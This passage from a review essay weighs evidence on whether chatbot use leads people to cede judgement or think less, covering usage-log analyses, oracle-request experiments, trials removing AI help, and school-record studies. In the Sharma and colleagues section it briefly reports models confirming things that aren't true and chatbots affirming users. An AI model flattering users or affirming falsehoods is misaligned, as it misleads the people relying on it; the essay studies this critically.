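All these figures depend on a model's labels, which the researchers had little chance to test. In a trial on ten public conversations per category, the model's labels matched the researchers' only 56% of the time. The researchers then rewrote the instructions until the two sets of labels agreed completely, but agreement on the conversations used for tuning is weak evidence of accuracy on new ones. For privacy reasons, nobody could read the Claude conversations to check the labels. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how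 people use Claude* (2026), which describes the project, acknowledges that a poorly worded question can put conversations in misleading categories and that such errors are hard to catch. The sample came only from personal accounts, so it excludes people using Claude through an employer's business account.

Users seem to question work slightly less when it looks finished. Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) covers 9,830 conversations from one week in January. In the 12.3% that produced something like a document, an app or a piece of code, users gave more detailed instructions but were less likely to point out missing context (by 5.2 percentage points), check facts (3.7) or question the model's reasoning (3.1). The polished appearance may have made them less careful, as claim B would suggest. But people usually check an app by running it, which happens outside the chat, and they may care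 less about facts when they are designing a web page.

The same study found that users built on or refined earlier answers in 85.7% of conversations. The sample included only conversations with several exchanges, so the figure doesn't account for people who asked one question and stopped after the first answer.

### Asking a model to judge or decide

Questions about relationships, careers and one's own behaviour usually have no correct answer, so researchers can't plant a wrong one and count how many people follow it. Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Oracles*, looked instead at what people ask for. They call it "oracle" use when someone asks the model for an interpretation, a verdict, a decision or a message written from scratch. One example is "Does this text mean that she is upset?" Asking for a few ways to read the text doesn't count, since the person will have to choose between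 them.

In a preregistered experiment, 520 Americans discussed a real decision they were unsure about with one of three language models. Some knew they were talking to an AI. The others believed they were talking to another participant, whom the model was playing. Oracle requests made up 20.0% of messages in the first group and 11.1% in the second. In the first group, 65.4% of people made at least one such request, compared with 51.2% in the second.

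People therefore asked an AI to decide for them more readily than they asked a person. The cause is less clear, because a model replies differently when it plays a human stranger than when it acts as an assistant, and this may have changed what people asked. Half of the people who thought they were talking to a stranger also asked for a ready-made judgement. Asking "What should I do?" is an ordinary way to start a conversation about a problem, and it doesn't commit anyone to following the answer. In Maier and colleagues' experiment, people admired a model's advice about charity but did not donate more.

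The model's behaviour also had a small effect. Cheng and colleagues reanalysed a three-week study in which 1,015 people talked to a chatbot that affirmed them, one that challenged them or one that did neither. Oracle requests made up 5.4% of messages to the affirming chatbot, 5.5% to the challenging one and 4.4% to the third. Since the affirming and challenging chatbots had about the same effect, people may have been responding to firm opinions rather than to flattery.

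Cheng and colleagues had 52 regular users analyse their own chat histories with a tool that kept the conversations private. Across 140,834 messages sent between December 2022 and August 2026, the share of oracle requests rose steadily. The participants were not typical, because the researchers selected people who already used chatbots for personal questions, and only 52 of the 139 who qualified finished the study. Chatbots also improved greatly over those years. People may have been sensibly asking a better adviser for more direct answers, or they may have been growing dependent, and the data don't show which.

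Only 12 of these 52 users correctly named the role in which they used AI most often. The group also tended to overestimate how often they asked for help thinking something through. After seeing the results, 23 said they used AI more than they would like, 25 said the amount was about right and four wanted to use it more.

That is a reason to be cautious about interviews, which otherwise give a fairly reassuring picture. For *Beyond Tools*, Kim, Choe and colleagues (2025) interviewed seven heavy users in South Korea, who said they chose carefully what to hand over. One doctoral student gave his coursework to a chatbot so that he could concentrate on research. Others asked about clothes or housing when they already leaned towards an option and wanted reassurance. These accounts are plausible but self-reported, and some participants also said they adopted suggestions on low-priority matters without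 further analysis.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of people ceding their judgement to a language model, covers 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Several authors work at Anthropic, which makes Claude. The researchers looked for conversations that could lead users to form false beliefs, make moral judgements that were not really their own, or act in ways that did not reflect their values. They rated each of these risks as none, mild, moderate or severe.

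Severe cases were rare. The most common type, at 0.076% of conversations, was the potential for false beliefs, which mainly involves a model confirming things that aren't true. Handing over moral judgements and handing over personal decisions, the two types closer to ceding judgement, were rarer, though each occurred in more than 0.01% of conversations.

Moderate cases were much more common on some subjects than others. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle were rated at least moderate on one of the three types, compared with about 5% on health and under 1% on software. Since software made up about 40% of all conversations, an overall average is a poor estimate for people who come for personal advice.

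These ratings describe what could happen, but Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that it had, such as a user sending a message the model had written and later regretting it. They found this kind of misaligned action in 0.018% of conversations, or about 270 of the 1.5 million. The true number is probably higher, because people who regret following a chatbot's advice may not go back and tell it.

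The model's ratings are approximate. More than 95% were within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels, and a mild case rated moderate would still fall within that margin.

The studies' rates differ enormously because they count different things.

| Study | What the researchers counted | Rate | Out of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues, experiment | Requests for a judgement, decision or ready-made message | 20.0% | Messages to an AI about a personal decision |
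| Cheng and colleagues, three-week study | The same, with a balanced chatbot | 4.4% | Messages |
| Shao and colleagues | Work done with little or no human involvement | 18.2% | About 245,000 conversations |
| Sharma and colleagues | At least moderate potential for distorted beliefs, judgements or actions | About 8% | Conversations on relationships and lifestyle |
| Sharma and colleagues | Signs of an action that did not reflect the user's values | 0.018% | 1.5 million conversations |

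The first row counts requests, whatever people did with the replies, and the last row counts only harm that users revealed in the chat. A writer could accurately quote the first to alarm readers or the last to calm them, but neither figure measures the share of people who have stopped thinking for themselves.

In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with at least moderate potential for distortion received more approval than average, which does support Shaw and Nave's worry that surrender feels good. Such conversations also seemed to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but Sharma and colleagues caution that the mix of people who leave ratings may have changed over that time.

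### What carries over, and what nobody has tested

The laboratory finding that bad advice lowers accuracy, even when people have other sources to consult, carries over best outside the laboratory. Qazi and colleagues found the same effect in trained physicians working on problems from their own field. The near-universal copying in the film-trivia experiments does not seem to carry over. Physicians given faulty advice probably still got most of the affected diagnoses right, and those given GPT-4 did not use most of the help it could have provided.

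Other results have not been tested outside the laboratory. No trial seems to have checked whether using a chatbot makes professionals less willing to say "I don't know". This matters because a physician who admits uncertainty may order the test that finds the problem. Researchers can't check this from the logs, which contain neither the right answers nor people's final decisions.

A better study would take place during real work. A hospital could randomly assign clinicians to work without a model, to see its suggestion first, or to see it only after recording a provisional diagnosis. Researchers could then compare each decision with the diagnosis that later tests confirmed. They could not ethically plant errors in the care of real patients, so they would have to rely on errors the model made in normal use. If the model were wrong in 5% of cases, they would need about 4,000 cases with a suggestion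 to observe 200 errors, and more if it were more accurate.

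## Whether shallower thinking persists after the model is gone

The strongest form of claim C says that people think less even after they stop using a chatbot. To test it, researchers have to take the model away and give people new problems. If former users then do worse, they may have given up sooner, missed out on practice, forgotten facts or relied more on misleading heuristics. Hardly any study has measured whether they rely more on heuristics.

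### Ten minutes of help, then none

The best causal evidence of harm comes from Liu, Christian and colleagues (a different team from the one that logged clicks and scrolling) in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026). They recruited 1,222 Americans online for three experiments and randomly gave about half of them access to GPT-5 in a sidebar. The assistant already had each problem and its solution, so participants could get the correct answer by typing "answer?". After a set of practice problems, the sidebar disappeared and everyone tried three more problems alone. Each experiment took about 13 to 15 minutes. Participants could skip any problem, and their pay didn't depend on their answers.

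The first two experiments used fraction problems, and the third used reading questions in the style of the SAT, an American college-admission test. The table shows the results on the three final problems.

| Experiment | People analysed | Correct, after using AI | Correct, without AI throughout | Skipped, after using AI | Skipped, without AI throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (fractions) | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
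| 2 (fractions) | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| 3 (reading) | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The losses in accuracy are 0.45, 0.20 and 0.42 standard deviations, and all three are statistically significant. The increase in skipping is significant in the first and third experiments but not in the second (p = 0.24), which was the largest experiment.

The first experiment probably overestimates the harm. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, but people with the assistant could get three right just by asking it. Together with a simple attention check, this rule removed 43 of the 163 people without AI and only six of the 191 with it. Removing the same share of the AI group would have excluded about 44 more people. If all 44 had scored zero on the final problems, the remaining AI users would have averaged about 75%, and the gap would have disappeared.

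That is the worst case, and the second experiment largely addresses it. Everyone first tried three easy fraction problems alone, and the researchers used those scores to decide whom to exclude. They excluded similar shares of both groups (11.7% and 12.9%), so the six-point gap is a more trustworthy estimate for fractions.

The loss seems to occur mainly among people who asked for answers. In the second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mostly asked the assistant for answers, 27% had asked for hints or clarification, and 12% had not used it. On the final problems, those who had asked for answers solved 65% and skipped 13%. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76% and skipped 5%, much like the group without AI. Those who had not used the assistant solved 89%.

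These people chose how to use the assistant, so the 24-point gap between the answer-seekers and the people who ignored it can't all be the assistant's doing. A better estimate starts from the randomised comparison. If the assistant made no difference to the other 39%, the whole six-point loss came from the answer-seekers:

6 ÷ 0.61 ≈ 10

Asking for answers would then have cost them about ten points on the final problems.

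### Less practice, a lost tool or less effort

The simplest explanation is that people who got answers from the assistant practised less. One of the three final fraction problems, (2/3 + 1/4) × 3/5, was also in the practice set, so people without AI had tried it a few minutes earlier.

Liu and colleagues point out that the answer-seekers scored 11 points lower on the final problems than on the opening ones, while people without AI scored about the same on both. But the opening problems all took one step and two of the three final problems took more, so a person whose ability had not changed would probably have scored lower at the end. People without AI may have avoided a drop because practice made up for the harder problems.

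Losing the tool may also have disrupted people's routine. In the second and third experiments, people without AI also had a sidebar, with worked examples or reading tips, and lost it when the others lost the assistant. This was a sensible precaution, but losing a few tips is very different from losing a tool that gives every answer. Liu and colleagues suggest that quick answers change people's sense of how long a problem should take, so that working alone feels like more effort than before. If so, the feeling might wear off after ten problems or last for months, but the researchers tested people only immediately after removing the assistant.

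Motivation could also explain some of the loss, because nobody earned anything by persisting. In Shaw and Nave's third study, pay and feedback together raised unaided accuracy by 22 points, so online participants could often try harder than they do. Paying for correct answers on the final problems would show how much of the gap comes from not trying.

A third group that spent the first ten minutes on something unrelated would help separate these explanations. If former AI users did as well as that group, they had only missed some practice, but if they did worse, using or losing the assistant had done further harm.

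### Giving up is not the same as taking a shortcut

Someone who gives up sooner does less working out, so the results support part of claim C. But skipping a problem isn't using a heuristic, because a heuristic produces an answer. For example, someone who adds 2/3 and 1/4 by adding the tops and the bottoms, and gets 3/7, has used a misleading shortcut, while someone who skips the sum has decided that it isn't worth the trouble.

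Skipped problems counted as wrong, so skipping explains some of the lower accuracy. In the first experiment, the AI group's skip rate was 9 percentage points higher and its solve rate was 17 points lower. In the second, its skip rate was 3 points higher and its solve rate was 6 points lower. Even if people would have solved every extra problem they skipped, skipping would account for only about half of the difference in accuracy.

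The rest came from wrong answers, and Liu and colleagues don't report what kind. Mistakes like 3/7 would suggest more reliance on shortcuts, while a slip in a long multiplication would not. In the reading experiment, they also counted any answer given in under five seconds as a skip, because nobody could have read the texts that quickly. Those guesses are closer to shallow thinking than pressing the skip button is.

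Skipping can also be good judgement. Marcoccia and colleagues counted a fall in "I don't know" answers as a loss, because people were giving wrong answers about films they couldn't remember. With fractions, most people could have found the answer with some work, so a rise in skipping is worrying. We can't tell much from either rate about how well people are thinking unless we know whether they could have answered correctly.

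### Trials with a longer delay

Other randomised trials disagree about whether using a model helps or harms later performance. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026), 211 American undergraduates had up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay. Only some were allowed to use AI. On a test without AI immediately afterwards, those students scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others. A week later they were still 3.9 points ahead, though this difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.068).

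Some of the immediate gain may come from cheating, because students who had been allowed AI broke the rules of the first test more often. Without the students who admitted cheating, the gain falls from 0.28 to 0.15 standard deviations. Nobody broke the rules in the second session.

Contractor and Reyes also pooled 14 other trials in which students took a test without AI, and found that students who had previously used AI scored 0.19 standard deviations higher on average. One of the 14 is the school trial by Bastani and colleagues, which people often cite as proof of harm. PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* reports that nearly 1,000 students in that trial had four 90-minute lessons with their usual notes, an ordinary chatbot, or a chatbot that teachers had adapted to protect learning. According to Contractor and Reyes, students with the ordinary chatbot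 later scored 0.19 standard deviations lower than those without a chatbot, while students with the adapted version scored about the same as those without one.

How students used the model probably explains much of the disagreement. In Contractor and Reyes's experiment, 61% of the AI users worked with the chatbot, mainly by asking for explanations, and 9% mostly had it do the work. That 9% submitted much better essays than students without AI, but no longer had an advantage when they wrote alone a week later. The comparison is only suggestive because the group was tiny and its members chose how to use the chatbot.

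Study time matters too, because people outside the laboratory often use a chatbot to finish sooner, whereas both groups in that experiment spent about the same time learning. *ChatGPT as a cognitive crutch*, by Barcaui (2025), let the time spent vary. He randomly assigned 120 Brazilian business students to prepare a presentation on artificial intelligence over two weeks, with or without ChatGPT. The ChatGPT group spent 3.2 hours on it and the other group spent 5.8.

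Barcaui gave the students a surprise test 45 days later, which appears to be the longest follow-up in any randomised study of this question. The ChatGPT group got 57.5% right and the others 68.5%. Adjusting for study time shrank the gap from 11 points to 6.5. But students chose how long to study, so the adjustment can't establish what the gap would have been if both groups had studied for the same amount of time.

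The test asked about artificial intelligence, so it measured students' knowledge of that subject, not their general reasoning. Only 85 of the 120 students took it, and nobody checked whether the group without ChatGPT had avoided AI. Barcaui says the ChatGPT group forgot faster, but he didn't test anyone straight after the presentations, and his forgetting curves start both groups at 100%. The ChatGPT group may instead have learned less to begin with and forgotten at the same rate.

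An experiment on creative tasks comes closer to measuring how people think. In *When ChatGPT is gone* (2024), 61 students worked on such tasks over several days, some with ChatGPT and some alone. The ChatGPT users did better while they had it. Without it, on the seventh day and again about a month later, their performance returned to its starting level, with no lasting gain or loss. However, their ideas remained more alike. This could be a lasting change in how they came up with ideas, or they may have remembered some of ChatGPT's.

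The evidence on working adults is thin and mixed. Contractor and Reyes cite a study by Shen and Tamkin, which found that programmers who used AI to learn an unfamiliar set of tools scored substantially lower on a later test taken without it. They also cite work by Autor and colleagues, which found that an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not of junior ones. People who already have a skill may learn from seeing a good draft, while beginners may need to write their own.

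### School results before and after ChatGPT

Some researchers have looked for effects in existing school records, which cover far more people and much longer periods than the trials do. In *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026) analysed data from ALEKS, an online mathematics platform. The researchers are from the University of California, Irvine, and McGraw Hill, which owns ALEKS. They compared word problems, which a student can paste into a chatbot, with graph problems, which require moving points and lines on the screen. Anything that affected all of mathematics equally, such as a weaker year group, should have changed results on both.

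Over the 11 quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time college students spent learning word problems fell by 26.9% relative to graph problems. The drop was 31.3% in high school and 9.0% in middle school, with no detectable change among ten- and eleven-year-olds. On a college placement test, students also sped up on word problems when they were unsupervised, but not when they were supervised.

The researchers then looked at 6,698 answers to randomly chosen questions on supervised placement tests. The odds of solving a word problem fell by 25% relative to graph problems (95% interval 2% to 44%). If students would otherwise have solved 60% of the word problems, this drop means they solved about 53%. On unsupervised tests the odds rose by 85%, presumably because some students got help from a chatbot.

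Rismanchian and colleagues call the pattern a sign of cognitive surrender across the population. Their supervised results fit a different explanation at least as well. Under supervision, students spent about as long on word problems as before but solved fewer of them. People who had grown used to grabbing the first answer, or to giving up, should have become faster. These students seem to have kept trying and lacked the skill, as we would expect if they had practised less. (Time is a rough guide to thinking, and the times and scores come from separate sets of data.)

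Nobody observed whether these students used AI. The study times and test scores also come from different students, so the researchers can't show that the students who rushed their practice were the ones who later did badly.

Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026), in *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, did ask about AI use. They followed 26,811 Chinese secondary-school students over 30 months and compared those who started using AI with those who never did. Six months after students started using AI, their homework scores were 18% higher and homework took them 30% less time, but their monthly closed-book exam scores were 20% lower. Scores fell by 18% in the college entrance exam and 24% in the high-school entrance exam, and the full loss took about two years to appear. If that is right, short trials may miss most of the harm.

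The losses were concentrated among the 81% of AI users who finished homework unusually fast. Users who spent as long on it as non-users lost little. But students were surveyed only once, at the end, about when they had started using AI, and some may have turned to it because they were losing interest in school or falling behind. Strömberg and colleagues have to assume that users' and non-users' scores would have changed in the same way without AI.

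In both sets of school records, students lost access to AI only during the exam and could use it again that evening, so the results can't show whether the effects would fade after a few months without it.

The colonoscopy study by Budzyń and colleagues (2025), which often comes up in these discussions, raised the concern that doctors who had worked with an AI system became less skilled at examinations without it. The system was not a language model, and the study was observational, so changes in patients, staff or workload could have contributed. Doctors used to a system that points out growths may search less carefully without one, which would be a serious loss of skill, but searching an image is very different from weighing an argument.

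### Fifty-four essay writers

*Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna et al., 2025) is the best-known study of lasting effects and one of the weakest. Over three sessions, 54 people wrote essays using a language model, a search engine or no tool, while electrodes on the scalp recorded their brain activity. Eighteen of them returned for a fourth session, in which those who had used the model wrote without it and those who had used no tool wrote with the model.

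The model users showed the weakest connections between brain regions, felt the least ownership of their essays and were worst at quoting from them. Some of these differences remained when they wrote without the model in the fourth session. Kosmyna and colleagues concluded that prolonged use may impair learning, an effect they called "cognitive debt".

Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Commentary on Your Brain on ChatGPT*, criticise almost every step of the study. They calculate that the design needed about 159 participants for a 95% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. Researchers often accept an 80% chance, but 18 people split between two groups would be far too few for either. Some comparisons of essay topics used only two to four essays per group.

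Their objections to the brain analysis are more serious. Kosmyna and colleagues ran up to 1,000 statistical tests on pairs of electrodes, without clearly explaining how they chose the tests or corrected for running so many. With 1,000 tests and the usual threshold of 5%, about 50 would appear significant by chance. Kosmyna and colleagues also counted a connection as significant if it was stronger in one group than in another. A group with fewer such connections doesn't necessarily have less brain activity, and in one frequency band the model users had more of them than the people who wrote alone. Weaker connections could also reflect lower motivation or a different way of working.

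Stanković and colleagues also found contradictions in the reporting. In one place, the people who switched from the model to writing alone quoted their essays more accurately than those who switched the other way, but the discussion has the reverse. Even without this mistake, quoting is a poor test of thinking, because people remember their own sentences better than ones a machine wrote for them, and they can forget the wording of an argument they understand well.

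The fourth session can't separate a lasting effect of the model from other causes. The people who had used the model were writing alone for the first time in the study, on topics they had seen before, while the others had already written alone three times. No group kept the same tool for comparison.

A month-long study of news has a similar gap. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) found that talking to an AI helped people judge news items at the time, but that their ability to spot new false items without it fell by 15.3% over the month. This task is much closer to claim C than a test of fractions is, because people had to judge unfamiliar claims for themselves. But the study had no comparison group, as Trattner (2026) points out in *Verification Learning Theory*. People who never talked to the AI might have got worse as well, for instance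 because they were tired of the task or the later items were harder.

### Why surveys can't show which came first

Gerlich's 2025 survey, which the United Nations panel cites, linked heavier AI use to weaker critical thinking, but either could cause the other. In Shaw and Nave's experiments, people who got less enjoyment from effortful thinking opened the chat more often. Age or education could also produce the link by affecting both. Younger people, for example, might use AI more and have had less practice at weighing arguments.

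Liu and colleagues' second experiment shows how misleading such a comparison can be. Among people with access to the assistant, the share of problems solved was 24 points lower for those who asked it for answers than for those who never used it. In the randomised comparison, access lowered the share solved by six points on average.

The bias can also make AI look less harmful than it is. In Contractor and Reyes's experiment, students who had the AI do their work had started with higher test scores than those who asked it for explanations, so a survey of a similar group could understate the harm.

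Surveys of AI use also depend on what people admit or remember. Rismanchian and colleagues describe an earlier study of 70 undergraduates in which more than half of those whose work showed clear signs of AI use denied it. People judge the effects poorly too. Students who had not been allowed AI in Contractor and Reyes's experiment guessed that it would have raised their later test scores by 25.5 points, over six times the measured gain. Asking the same people again a year later would help show whether heavy use comes before a decline in thinking, but it couldn't rule out other causes.

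### A trial that would settle it

A good trial would teach people a kind of judgement that has a tempting shortcut. Trattner proposes using the task of deciding whether evidence supports a claim. For example, the claim might be that a reading app helps adults who are learning a second language, when the only trial of the app tested children. People may be tempted to accept the claim because the app worked in that trial, but they should withhold judgement because children may differ from adults. Trattner has so far tested his theory only in simulations.

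Researchers could randomly assign adults to practise judging such claims for the same amount of time each week for three months. One group would see a model's verdict first, another would give their own judgement before seeing it, and a third would work without a model. Everyone would get the correct explanation after each claim. Three months after the last session, everyone would judge new claims alone and could answer "I don't know".

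The tempting response should be right for half of the new claims. If former model users did worse only on the claims where it is wrong, they would be relying more on the shortcut. If they did worse on both halves, they might have learned less or stopped trying. Paying a random half of each group for correct answers would show how much of the difference depends on effort.

The researchers could then ask people directly whether the trial had tested the right kind of person. Someone who answers correctly but accepted the claim a few minutes earlier knows the rule and didn't think to use it. That would be good evidence of shallow thinking, and no existing study of language models seems to have measured it after such a delay.

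The trial would need roughly 390 people per group at the final test to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, about the size of the loss in Liu and colleagues' second experiment. Barcaui lost 29% of the students in his study over 45 days. At that rate, the trial should start with about 550 people per group, and probably more, since the delay would be twice as long.

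It should also include a task that no group had practised, such as puzzles in the style of the Cognitive Reflection Test. If former model users did worse only on health or education claims, that would mean they had failed to learn one skill. If they also gave the tempting wrong answers to the puzzles more often, the habit of shallower thinking would have spread beyond the work they had given to the model.
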